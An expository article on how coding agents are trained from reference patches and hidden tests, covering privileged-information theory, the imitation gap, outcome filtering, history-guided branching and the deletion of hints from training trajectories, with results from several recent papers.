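# Training Coding Agents with Reference Patches and Hidden Tests Without Leaking the Answer

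## The answer key in software tasks, and why copying an informed teacher can fail

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, run commands, edit code and read the results until it has a change to submit. Developers train such agents largely on problems that people have already solved. Open-source projects keep public records of reported bugs and the code changes that fixed them, so every fixed bug can serve as an exercise with a known answer.

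Trainers usually use the answer for grading. A program applies the agent's change, runs the project's tests and records whether they pass. A fix written by someone who knew the project also contains information about how to solve the problem, such as which file matters and which convention the project follows. Trainers can use that information to produce better demonstrations for the agent to learn from. But the agent will later face bugs nobody has fixed, with only the bug report and the code, and demonstrations made using the answer may teach it to act as though it still had one.

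### One task and its parts

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on building training data for coding agents, gives a full example of such an exercise, based on a bug in moto. Moto is a Python library that simulates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test their programs without renting real servers. A user reported that the function `describe_security_group_rules` ignored its filter. The user had asked for the rules of one security group, which is a named set of firewall rules. They expected one rule but got two, because the function returned the rules of every group.

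The developer fixed this by changing one line. The old line looked in the request for a parameter named exactly `Filter`, but requests carry numbered keys such as `Filter.1.Name`. The lookup found nothing, and code further down treated "no filter" as "every group matches". The new line calls `_filters_from_querystring`, a helper function that the neighbouring functions in the same file already used.

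As a training task, the bug has five parts:

$$\mathcal{I} = (d,\ R,\ E,\ \mathcal{T},\ p^\star)$$

Here $d$ is the issue text, which is the user's report. $R$ is the repository just before the fix. $E$ is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can view files, run shell commands and edit code. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tests that decide whether a fix works, and $p^\star$ is the reference patch, the change the human developer made. The agent gets $d$, $R$ and $E$. Whoever builds the training data withholds the patch and the tests from the agent, which is why the tests are called hidden.

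The tests need checking because they can miss the bug. Moto's existing test for this function passed with the bug in place because it looked for a match among the returned rules but never counted them. Some tasks taken from real projects also don't work as supplied. The moto task comes from SWE-Gym, a pool of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. *From Patches to Trajectories* could execute 2,126 of them and kept about 1,800 in which the environment worked and the reference patch passed its own tests.

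### What the student learns from

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. At turn $t$ the agent has before it the issue and everything that has happened so far,

$$h_t = (d,\ y_1, o_1,\ \dots,\ y_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

and it writes a response $y_t$, which consists of some reasoning and one action. The sandbox carries out the action and returns an observation $o_t$: the contents of a file, say, or the output of a test.

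In one successful attempt at the moto bug, the agent opens the request-handling file and sees the suspicious line. It reasons that the neighbouring function `describe_security_groups` should show how the project normally reads filters, so it searches the file for that function and finds the helper. The agent opens the file that defines the helper, then searches the other request handlers and finds that they use it too. It then plans to replace the call at line 197, makes the edit and runs its checks. Most attempts take longer than this suggests. The unaided successful runs that *From Patches to Trajectories* compared with its own averaged about 66 turns.

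The common way to teach from trajectories is supervised fine-tuning. A teacher, usually a stronger model, produces the trajectories, and the student, the model in training, learns to give the same responses in the same situations. Its loss is the negative log-probability of each teacher response given the visible prefix:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,y_t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

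$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of all prefix–response pairs from the retained trajectories, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ gives to the teacher's response. The average is over responses rather than over finished tasks. A trajectory of 66 turns therefore supplies 66 responses to imitate, and the passing test at the end does not distinguish the good ones from the rest. The student receives tool outputs as context but does not train to predict them.

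This loss does not depend on whether the teacher had grounds for what it did. If anything, it gives groundless steps more weight. If a response is treated as a single choice, one to which the student already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gives probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The responses with the lowest probability under the student therefore change its weights most, and a step that rests on hidden knowledge will often have low probability under a student without that knowledge.

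### Help that exists only during training

The idea of giving a learner extra help in training predates language models. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) observed that teachers had almost no role in the standard theory of machine learning, although human teachers give explanations, comments and comparisons along with their examples. They called this extra material privileged information, and had earlier called it hidden information. For a coding agent, it includes the reference patch, the hidden tests, a worked solution, and anything else the agent won't have once it is in use.

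Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) formalize this in *Learning Using Privileged Information*. Ordinary training data are pairs $(x, y)$ of a description and its correct label. Adding privileged information $x^\star$ turns them into triplets $(x, x^\star, y)$, but the goal is still a rule $f(x)$ that takes only $x$. One of their examples is predicting the outcome of surgery. The prediction must use only what doctors know beforehand, but the records of past patients also describe complications during the operation and symptoms in the weeks after it, which can help in finding a good rule. In another example, a pathologist's written report helps train a classifier that will later receive only the biopsy image.

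In the original method, the learned rule never takes $x^\star$ as an input, but during training $x^\star$ helps to estimate how far each example falls on the wrong side of an ideal boundary. A learner without this help must estimate those amounts from the same data it uses to find the boundary. If a teacher could supply them exactly, the error due to limited data would shrink in proportion to $1/\ell$ for $\ell$ examples instead of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate this as the difference between 320 examples and 100,000. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of recent self-distillation methods, summarizes the 2009 paper's rule for using such help: it is there for learning, not copying, and never enters the final decision.

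When a trainer shows the reference patch to the teacher model, privileged information gets into the labels, even though the trainer appears to follow this rule by never giving the student the patch as input. In the surgery example, $y$ records whether the patient recovered, which doesn't depend on what the teacher knows about the operation. In a trajectory, $y_t$ is what the teacher chose to do, and a teacher that has read the patch chooses differently from one that has not.

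### Four files and one bug

A small example shows the damage this can do. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of four files, the issue text gives no clue which, and a single search of the repository would reveal the right one. The teacher has seen the patch, so it skips the search and edits the correct file immediately. All its trajectories end in a working fix, so filtering them with the hidden tests would remove none.

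In the student's training data, the same kind of issue text is followed equally often by an edit to each of four files. To minimise its loss, the student must give each file a probability of 25%, so its first edit is right one time in four. An agent that searched before editing would be right every time, but would need one more step.

The loss also penalises the student for searching. Suppose the student starts out with a habit of searching first with probability $s$ and divides the rest evenly among the four edits. Its average loss at this step, in bits, is

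$$\log_2\frac{4}{1-s} \;=\; 2 + \log_2\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

The loss is 2 bits for a student that never searches, 3 bits for one that searches half the time, and infinite for one that always searches. Training therefore pushes the search probability $s$ to zero, so a model that used to search before editing will learn to stop.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. Let $S$ be the full situation, which the teacher may see, and $f(S)$ the part visible to the student. If the student can represent any policy that depends on what it sees, the best imitation is

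$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\ \big|\ f(S) = o\big],$$

the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look the same to the student. They call the resulting mismatch between student and teacher the imitation gap.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derives the minimum loss that must remain for language models. Write $A$ for the teacher's next choice, $R$ for the privileged reference and $Z$ for what the student sees. The smallest achievable divergence between teacher and student is the conditional mutual information $I(A; R \mid Z=z)$, the amount that the teacher's choice reveals about the reference beyond what the student can already tell. With four equally likely files and a teacher that is always certain, this is 2 bits, and further training of the student cannot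 remove it. The same proof shows that the best student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. In this example, the best student has the most uncertainty that four options allow.

Real issue texts usually contain some clue. Suppose the wording makes one file 70% likely to contain the bug and the other three 10% each. The averaged student then edits files in those proportions and hits the right one 52% of the time, or 70% if it always picks the most likely file. The unavoidable loss falls to about 1.36 bits. Both success rates are better than blind guessing, but the search finds the bug every time.

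The theorem also idealises training. A large network that sees only a few thousand tasks can lower its loss below the theoretical floor by memorising which fix went with which issue. The memorised pairs do not help on a new issue, where the student still edits without looking first. When such an edit is wrong, the student is in a situation that its training data never contained, because the informed teacher made no wrong edits to recover from.

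Weihs and colleagues built toy problems in which the same thing happens. In one, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a few cells around it. A sensible agent walks to either end and turns back if the goal is not there. A student that copies a teacher who can see the whole corridor steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. In experiments on a two-dimensional version, students did better the closer the teacher's field of view was to their own.

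Another problem from Weihs and colleagues suggests that later training may not repair the harm. An agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give a penalty of 2, and their places change every time. The informed teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2. Its imitator can't tell which door that is, so it picks among the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, while an agent that had learned the code would earn 1. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the reward alone, could in principle find the code. But after imitation it starts from a policy that no longer tries the first door, and Weihs and colleagues judge recovery practically impossible when the code is long. The coding student has better prospects because a pretrained model already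 knows how to search, but reward can only reinforce searching if the student sometimes tries it.

Their remedy was to have the student imitate the teacher only where a second network, limited to the student's observations, could predict the teacher's actions. Elsewhere, the student learned from reward. On thirteen tasks in grid worlds and simulators, this method did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone or fixed mixtures of the two.

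### When copying an informed teacher works

However, work in robotics has shown that a teacher can know more than its student and still teach it well. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained an agent to drive a simulated car using an exact overhead map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a second agent to imitate the first using only a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. The second agent completed every task in the original version of CARLA, a standard driving simulator benchmark, and committed about a tenth as many infractions as the best earlier system.

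They argue that driving from images combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act. The teacher had the map, so it only had to learn to act, and the student then mainly had to learn to see. This worked because things like red lights appeared in both the map and the camera image, so the student could recover from its own input most of what the teacher had acted on. But if the map showed a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the teacher would brake for a reason the student couldn't see, and the student could learn only to brake occasionally near vans.

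*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) studies a four-legged robot whose student controller cannot see the privileged information directly, even in principle. The simulator gave the walking controller 17 numbers describing its circumstances, including ground friction, load weight and motor strength, and an encoder compressed these into eight. A real robot has no such readings, so a second network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's own states and actions. It can do this because the same command moves a joint a little differently on ice than on gravel.

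Kumar and colleagues collected data for this second network by running the robot on the network's own estimates, including bad ones, and trained the network to correct them. If they had recorded a controller that was given the true values, the data would have included only smooth walking. They then ran the finished controller on a physical robot with no further training. The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, and got down a flight of stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts.

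Robert and Qader infer from these robots and the failures that Weihs and colleagues described that privileged information is safe to teach from if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. This is their reading of the literature, and their review covers mathematical reasoning rather than code, but formal work is consistent with it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that distilling an informed expert can miss near-optimal policies. It also proves that distillation succeeds efficiently under a "deterministic filter condition", which roughly requires that the learner's observations and actions so far determine the hidden state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares expert distillation with plain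 reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks, and finds that the better choice depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. This fits the paper's theory, in which distillation does well when the learner can approximately decode the hidden state.

Software only partly passes this test. The student can find nearly everything a reference patch presupposes, since it has the whole repository and can run the code. An exception is when a hidden test requires the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentions, which no amount of searching would turn up. But the student has to look for the evidence in a repository, whereas in the driving case it arrives at the moment of decision, and in the walking case it accumulates as the robot walks. An informed teacher doesn't need to look, so its trajectory leaves out the steps by which a student could have reconstructed what the teacher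 knew.

*RAIL* (2026), a robotics paper, illustrates the point with a grid world. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, so it moves toward the goal without ever turning. A student with a narrower view has to turn and look, but it can't learn when to do so by copying the teacher. *RAIL* therefore restricts the teacher during its own training, so that it can act only on a representation that the student can also recover. The equivalent for a coding agent is a teacher that performs the search and bases its edit on the result, regardless of what it already knows.

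### Three kinds of leakage

Researchers call it leakage when privileged information shapes what a student learns to say or do in a way that the student's visible context does not justify. They use the word for at least three things, and a method can avoid one and still have another.

The most obvious form of leakage is copied answer text. The trajectory quotes the patch, names a function that exists only in the hidden tests, or mentions "the reference solution". *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measures how many of its student's traces on TauBench, a test for tool-using agents, reveal privileged information, and finds that the share does not increase during training. This doesn't show whether the student has learned to act on things it has no way of knowing.

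An ungrounded leap is a step that relies on a fact the agent has not yet uncovered in the trajectory. The fact may well be true, and the step need not contain any suspicious wording. *From Patches to Trajectories* gives an example from the moto bug, in which the agent states, before reading the relevant function, that the filter fails because the lookup matches keys exactly. The diagnosis is correct, and a reader who knows the fix would accept it. But a student that imitates the step learns to state root causes it has not investigated, and on the next bug it will probably be wrong. The direct edits in the four-file case are also ungrounded leaps.

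Privileged information can also change a model's habits. A teacher that knows the answer hesitates less, explores fewer alternatives and checks its work less often. Each of its steps may still be well supported by what came before, so the change shows only in how often these behaviors occur across many trajectories. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) measured this in models that reason at length before they answer. As the teacher received more privileged context, the reasoning had fewer points where it could branch, and the training signal made words that mark self-correction less likely, "but" most of all. Models tuned only to follow instructions showed almost no such effect. Robert and Qader report that the reasoning models' accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms. This evidence comes from mathematics, so applying it to coding agents is an inference.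 Coding agents have more to lose, because reproducing a bug and rerunning the tests are habits of this kind.

Methods for training coding agents differ in how directly the answer influences the text the student learns from. Its influence is least direct in outcome filtering, where a blinded teacher, which has no privileged information in its context, makes several complete attempts and the hidden tests only select which to keep. A less cautious approach gives the teacher hints drawn from the answer while it works, then deletes them before the student trains on the attempt. P2T, the method of *From Patches to Trajectories*, converts the patch into a graph of facts to be discovered and lets a model redirect individual steps of otherwise blinded attempts toward the facts still missing. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the text, and a copy of the model that can see the answer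 scores it token by token.

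## Using the answer only to choose among blind attempts

The strictest way to use the answer is to hide it from the teacher, the model that writes the demonstrations. The teacher makes its attempts without seeing the answer, and a program then uses the hidden tests or the reference patch to decide which attempts to keep, without editing them.

This rule avoids the imitation gap because a blinded teacher has nothing in its context that the student will lack. If the teacher opens the right file, either the issue and its earlier observations pointed there or it guessed. Guessing is the rule's weakness, but the tests remove most guesses because most are wrong.

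Suppose a blinded teacher attempts the four-file bug 100 times. It searches before editing in 80 attempts and edits a file at random in the other 20. All 80 searches lead to a working fix, and so do about 5 of the guesses. Keeping only the attempts that pass the tests therefore cuts the share of guesses from 20% to about 6%. An informed teacher's attempts would all pass, so the same tests would remove none of them.

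### Outcome filtering

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) established this approach for coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They had the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the SWE-Gym tasks, and kept 491 attempts whose final patch passed the hidden tests. These attempts came from 294 tasks and averaged about 19 turns. Fine-tuning an open model with 32 billion parameters on them raised the share of issues it resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, from 7.0% to 20.6%.

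Those scores are now out of date, but the recipe became standard. *R2E-Gym* (2025) applied it to 4,578 task environments and got 3,321 passing trajectories from 2,048 of them. *SWE-smith* (2025) likewise trains its student model only on attempts that resolved the issue.

The first experiments showed two problems. One is that easy tasks are overrepresented in the training data. If a teacher makes 30 attempts at each task, a task it nearly always solves supplies almost 30 trajectories, while a hard one supplies one or none. Pan and colleagues therefore limited how many trajectories each task could contribute. Keeping at most two per task, with preference for those that took the fewest turns, worked slightly better than training on every attempt that passed.

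The other problem appeared when Pan and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own successful attempts as training data. The model made six attempts at each task, 868 of which passed, and they retrained the base model on these together with the original 491. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue benchmark, the score fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. The model had seen no privileged text while producing any of these trajectories, so keeping the answer out is not enough to make data good. With a more constrained agent framework, two rounds of the same procedure did raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 10.0%.

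### How much a choice can give away

The strict view has an advantage that none of its rivals can match: one can calculate a ceiling on the leakage. Suppose the teacher makes $K$ blinded attempts $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$, and a selector that knows the complete answer picks attempt number $J$. Write $a$ for the answer, meaning the patch and the tests together, and $x$ for what the teacher sees. The information that the chosen attempt carries about the answer satisfies

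$$I(a;\tau_J \mid x)\ \le\ \underbrace{I(a;\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K \mid x)}_{=\,0}\ +\ I(a;J \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_K,x)\ \le\ \log_2 K .$$

The first term is zero because the teacher wrote the attempts without the answer. All that the selector adds is the number $J$, and a number between 1 and $K$ holds at most $\log_2 K$ bits. That makes 2 bits for four attempts and just under 5 for thirty, however long the patch is and however cleverly the selector chooses. (A selector that may also reject all the attempts has $K+1$ options, which hardly changes the figure.)

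Outcome filtering keeps every attempt that passes, so it needs a slightly different calculation. Let $\pi(\tau \mid x)$ be the probability that the blinded teacher produces attempt $\tau$, and let $p$ be the probability that an attempt passes. Among the retained attempts the distribution is

$$q(\tau) = \frac{\pi(\tau \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ passes}]}{p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

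Every passing attempt becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate, and every failing attempt is discarded. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports a pass rate of 29% for Qwen3-Coder-480B working blind on the usable SWE-Gym tasks, which gives a factor of about 3.4 and a shift of 1.8 bits. If 1% of the teacher's attempts show a bad habit, at most 3.4% of the retained attempts can show it. For GLM-5, the paper's second teacher, the pass rate was 35% and the shift is 1.5 bits.

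These figures pool all the tasks, so they combine the drift toward tasks the teacher finds easy with the preference for passing attempts within each task. Only that preference can teach the student anything about how to fix a particular bug, and its contribution, averaged over the retained attempts, must be less than 1.8 bits.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are blind. If the teacher's pretraining data included the fix, or the teacher finds it in the repository's commit history, the teacher brings in information that the formula doesn't include.

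Even when the assumption holds, a few bits of selection can let a lucky guess through. If the hidden test demands the exact wording of an unmentioned error message, and a blinded teacher guesses that wording once in a hundred attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts passes. The surviving trajectory contains the right wording and no reason for it, just as if the teacher had copied it from the patch, and it carries $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of the answer. More attempts make such a lucky pass more likely. The damage is probably modest, because every attempt at that task had to guess some wording, so the filter changed which guess the student sees without making guessing more common.

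The same arithmetic explains why selection takes so many attempts. The teacher needs $1/p$ attempts on average for each one that passes, so steering it by $b$ bits takes about $2^b$ attempts. If a fix depends on a choice that the blinded teacher makes once in a thousand tries, selection needs about a thousand attempts to get it, while a ten-bit hint would need only one. Anyone who relaxes the strict rule does so, in effect, to avoid these extra attempts.

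### Weak steps behind a passing patch

The ceiling applies only to what the selector reveals, not to the quality of what the blinded teacher wrote. A long attempt can contain a lot of poor work and still end in a patch that passes. *From Patches to Trajectories* examined the trajectories that outcome filtering retains from SWE-Gym. Although their patches passed, 7.6% of the trajectories with Qwen3-Coder-480B as teacher and 9.3% with GLM-5 had used all 100 permitted steps without the agent declaring itself finished. Of the steps that viewed a file, 6.8% and 8.6% respectively returned to content the agent had already seen.

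Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, tried to quantify passing attempts with a weak process. They ran OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, with eight different models on SWE-bench Verified tasks, and analysed the 47 tasks that at least five attempts had solved. Their program labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. To score an attempt from 0 to 100, it merges the other passing attempts at the same task into a graph of known routes to a fix. The score depends on how well the attempt matches those routes, and on whether it moves forward in a sensible order or keeps backtracking and retrying.

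Of 1,136 passing attempts, 122 (10.7%) scored below 47, and Sahoo and colleagues call these Lucky Passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another, so the choice of teacher matters a great deal. The label covers blind retries, edits that repeatedly break the same thing, and missing checks. It doesn't mean that the agent guessed a detail it couldn't have known, and the program doesn't check whether the agent's claims followed from what it had read. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since it comes from the score that best separated passing from failing attempts in a pilot study. Because these are attempts at benchmark tasks, the figure is only a rough guide to what a filtered training set would contain.

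Some weak steps are easy to find because the sandbox reports them. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches each trajectory for error messages from the environment, such as the one returned when the agent asks for line 381 of a 380-line file. It leaves the faulty step in the context but excludes it from the loss, so the student learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. Errors from reproducing the bug or running the tests don't count as faults, because a careful agent should provoke them.

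On SWE-bench Verified, their 8-billion-parameter student resolved 42.2% of issues with this masking and 40.2% without it, and their 32-billion-parameter student resolved 52.6% and 50.4%. The benefit looks smaller in *From Patches to Trajectories*, which applied the masking to its own filtered data and found gains between 0 and 1.0 points in eight comparisons. The method only catches mistakes that produce an error message, so it misses cases where an agent announces a root cause before reading the code.

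Tao and colleagues also kept attempts that failed the tests but found every file the reference patch changes, using them as training examples for locating bugs. Adding about 4,000 such attempts raised the smaller student's score from 41.0% to 42.2%. This method uses the reference patch more than plain outcome filtering does, but still only to choose among attempts written without it.

They depart from strict blinding in one place. Nearly 14,000 of their 32,000 tasks are synthetic. For these, a program damages working code, and a language model that sees the reference patch, test files and logs writes the bug report. About 9,100 of the 14,100 fully successful trajectories come from these tasks. The student reads the same report as the teacher and can draw the same inferences from it, so this isn't leakage in the usual sense. But a report written with knowledge of the fix may point to it more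 clearly than a user's report would, and a student trained on such reports could come to rely on that help.

### The tasks that yield nothing

The biggest drawback of outcome filtering is that it discards every task the teacher never solves, and a student would presumably have the most to learn from those tasks. On SWE-Gym, *From Patches to Trajectories* found that 70.2% of the tasks produced no training data with Qwen3-Coder-480B as teacher, and 64.7% with GLM-5, because the teacher never produced a passing patch.

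Making more attempts helps only a little. In the paper, four full passes with Qwen3-Coder-480B took about 272 GPU-hours and solved only 34.3% of the tasks at least once. If every task had the same 29% chance of success, four attempts at each would have solved about 75%. So the teacher solves about a third of the tasks most of the time (about 85% on average, dividing 29 by 34.3) and almost always fails on the rest.

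If the teacher passes about 85% of the time on the tasks that supply the data, then choosing among its attempts at one of those tasks shifts them by only about a quarter of a bit, so nearly all of the 1.8-bit shift is toward easy tasks. Outcome filtering leaks very little in practice, mainly because it has few real choices to make. On the hard tasks, where knowing the answer could make a real difference, there is usually no passing attempt to choose. *From Patches to Trajectories* argues for a less strict method based on these hard tasks, and reports gains of up to 10.8 points over outcome filtering.

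### Steering blind attempts by their own history

A training pipeline can get more from a blinded teacher without showing it the answer. In *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model GLM-5.1 made five independent attempts at each of 300 issues and failed all five times on 212 of them. The failures were repetitive. On 93 of those 212 issues, every attempt that produced a patch changed exactly the same files. The first five attempts could therefore be used to predict where a sixth was likely to go wrong.

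Li and colleagues' method, SWE-Trail, keeps the history of earlier attempts in a separate program called the collector, which decides where to spend extra effort. The agent writes everything from its ordinary context. Li and colleagues argue that if the agent were given the history as advice, it would reason from something the student will never have, which makes earlier attempts privileged information, just like a patch.

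Before a new attempt begins, a language model without access to the reference patch reads the earlier attempts and their outcomes and runs read-only checks on the repository. It then writes rules for recognizing, from what the agent has done so far, situations worth a second look. The agent starts work as usual. When a rule matches, the collector saves the state of the sandbox and the conversation and samples eight next actions from the agent. It keeps the first as the default and picks at most one alternative that differs in substance. If there is one, both actions are run from the saved state until each has produced two observations. A selector that doesn't know which is the default compares the results, and the alternative wins only if it has clearly made better progress. The agent continues from the winning route, and the other route never enters the training record. Each attempt contains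 at most one such comparison.

In one Rust project, for example, all five earlier attempts made the same one-line edit to a list of keywords, then kept reading code without testing the change. The resulting rule matched whenever the agent had edited something, had not tested it since, and had spent at least three of its last ten actions reading or searching. When a new attempt matched the rule, the default action was to read more files, but one of the other seven proposals was to run the project's test suites. The collector tried both and kept the one that ran the tests. Four of the five new attempts at this issue succeeded.

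The counting argument above also applies here. Li and colleagues train on all five new attempts, whether or not they pass, so the hidden tests can influence those attempts only through the outcomes of the five earlier ones. If each outcome is just a pass or fail, the tests contribute at most five bits per task, shared among all five new attempts.

To test the method, Li and colleagues trained a 124-billion-parameter student on 1,500 trajectories from each of several sources, all for the same 300 training issues. They trained it three times per source and averaged the results. H5 is the full method with five earlier attempts as history. H0 is the same method without history, so its rules come only from the issue and the repository. The scores are the percentages of issues resolved on SWE-bench Multilingual (300 issues) and SWE-bench Pro (731 issues).

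| Source of the training trajectories | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 63.33 | 41.22 |
| H0: branching without history | 63.44 | 41.95 |
| H5: branching guided by five earlier attempts | 65.67 | 42.82 |
| H10: as H5, with ten earlier attempts | 65.89 | 42.95 |
| As H5, but branching at a random point | 64.22 | 41.54 |
| As H5, but keeping a random route | 64.78 | 41.63 |
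| As H5, but with a stricter selector | 63.89 | 41.91 |
| Best five of ten independent attempts | 64.11 | 41.86 |
| Best five of five independent and five H5 attempts | 66.22 | 43.14 |
| Independent attempts, successes labelled as such | 64.00 | 40.86 |
| Independent attempts, minor steps cut from successes | 64.44 | 40.77 |
| Independent attempts, tool errors masked in successes | 64.56 | 41.63 |
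| Agent reads advice drawn from five earlier attempts | 62.00 | 38.44 |

H5 scores 2.33 points higher than independent attempts on Multilingual and 1.60 points higher on Pro. On both benchmarks, each of its three training runs beat all three baseline runs. The one-sided p-value is 0.05, the lowest possible in this significance test with three runs per method.

It is less certain that the history produced these gains. H0 beat independent attempts by only 0.11 and 0.73 points, and H5 beat H0 by 2.22 and 0.87, but the 95% intervals for H5's two leads over H0 both include zero. A second, much weaker student with 14 billion parameters provides better evidence. With that student, H5 beat H0 by 1.67 and 1.60 points, and every H5 run scored higher than every H0 run. The two random controls also suggest that the history helps. Choosing either the branching point or the surviving route at random lowered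 the score by between 0.9 and 1.4 points, although the controls' individual runs overlap with those of H5.

H5 also needs five attempts to learn from before it makes its own five, so a fairer comparison might be the best five of ten independent attempts, with a program ranking the passing ones first. H5 still beats that baseline by 1.56 and 0.96 points. Mixing the two kinds of attempt and then selecting did best, so the benefits of filtering and steering seem to add up. Doubling the history from five attempts to ten barely improved the results and used 12.9% more tokens.

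The method gets this effect while changing surprisingly little. In H5, the alternative route won in 362 of the 1,500 attempts, so about three quarters of the trajectories followed the agent's default action throughout. The number of passing attempts rose only slightly, to 345, compared with 329 for H0 and 292 for independent sampling. H0 supplied most of the extra successes but hardly improved the student on Multilingual, which suggests that counting passing attempts is a poor way to judge training data. The agent did work differently, though. The average number of actions fell from 43.4 with independent attempts to 39.5 with H5, and the average number of times the agent reread a file fell from 8.8 to 7.0. On new issues, the students trained on H5 also took fewer actions and reread less than those trained on H0.

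But nearly all attempts at the hard tasks still failed. On the 212 issues that had defeated all five earlier attempts, 26 of the 1,060 new attempts passed with history and 23 without. Steering can only choose among actions that the agent proposes. When Li and colleagues re-examined 18 of the comparisons, the most common limitation was that the eight proposals covered the useful actions only partly or poorly.

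### When the agent reads the advice

The last row of the table bears most directly on the strict view. In this condition, which Li and colleagues adapted from an earlier method called SWE-Exp, the agent read a message summarising the experience of the same five attempts, and the message stayed in the training record. The students scored 1.33 points lower on Multilingual and 2.78 points lower on Pro than those trained on independent attempts. No other source fell below independent attempts on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that the students may have learned to rely on advice that wasn't there when they were tested.

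An obvious remedy is to delete the advice before training. A separate experiment tested this, using a reviewer that added advice to the conversation while the agent worked. It compared two training sets made from the same 1,500 trajectories. One kept the advice, and the other removed it along with any reasoning that explicitly credited it, but left all the actions and the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

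| Training set | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 63.33 | 41.22 |
| Advice kept | 64.56 | 41.63 |
| Advice deleted | 63.00 | 42.23 |

Deleting the advice lowered the score by about 1.6 points on one benchmark and raised it by 0.6 on the other. Keeping the advice gave better results than independent attempts on both. The SWE-Exp message had the opposite effect, so visible advice can't be harmful in every form. Some of these differences may be noise, since training runs on the same data sometimes differed by three points. The experiment gives no support to the idea that deletion makes such trajectories safe, and there is good reason to doubt it, because the agent had read the advice when it chose its actions. After deletion, the student still learns to copy those actions but may see no reason for some of them.

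## Giving hints and then removing them from the record

Deleting advice gave mixed results in the SWE-Trail experiments, but several training methods depend on it to get data from the many tasks that a blinded teacher never solves. These methods give the agent a hint drawn from the answer, keep the attempt if it passes the tests, and then remove the hint or its traces, so that the student trains on what looks like an unaided success.

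### Showing the answer and asking for the reasoning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied an early form of this idea to question answering. They had a language model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that reached the correct answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. The loop stalls when the only questions left are ones the model always gets wrong. For those, they used a step they called rationalization, in which they put the correct answer in the prompt, asked the model for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt.

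On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. It also sped up learning to add, with accuracy on two-digit sums rising from under 1% to 32% after one round of training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but rationalization had contributed just 0.5% of the training problems there, so it had little chance to help. An alternative, sampling more varied attempts without the answer, made the models worse because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

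There is a good theoretical case for the method. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the correct answer and $r$ for the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as a way to sample from $p(r \mid x, y)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r \mid x, y) \;=\; \frac{p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)} .$$

This is the model's unaided distribution, reweighted toward reasoning that leads to the answer. Outcome filtering produces the same distribution but needs many more attempts. If a model that had seen the answer followed this formula exactly, the hint would only save computing time.

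But nothing forces the model to follow it. With the answer in its prompt, a model can write things it would almost never have written unaided, and checking the final answer no longer catches them. In the four-file example, the informed teacher skipped the search and still passed every time. Zelikman and colleagues noticed something similar in their models' output, which sometimes stated that the question implied the answer without giving a reason. They don't attribute this to rationalization, but it is what one would expect from a model that had been given the answer.

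### How much an informed teacher may use

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) studied how freely a teacher can use hidden information. In their method, LEAP, the student acts first. A teacher with access to the hidden information then reviews the student's failed attempts and rewrites the reasoning and action at the steps that need correcting. The student trains on the corrections and tries again, for several rounds. The teacher is instructed to use the hidden information without revealing it. There is no hint to delete because that information never enters the student's context.

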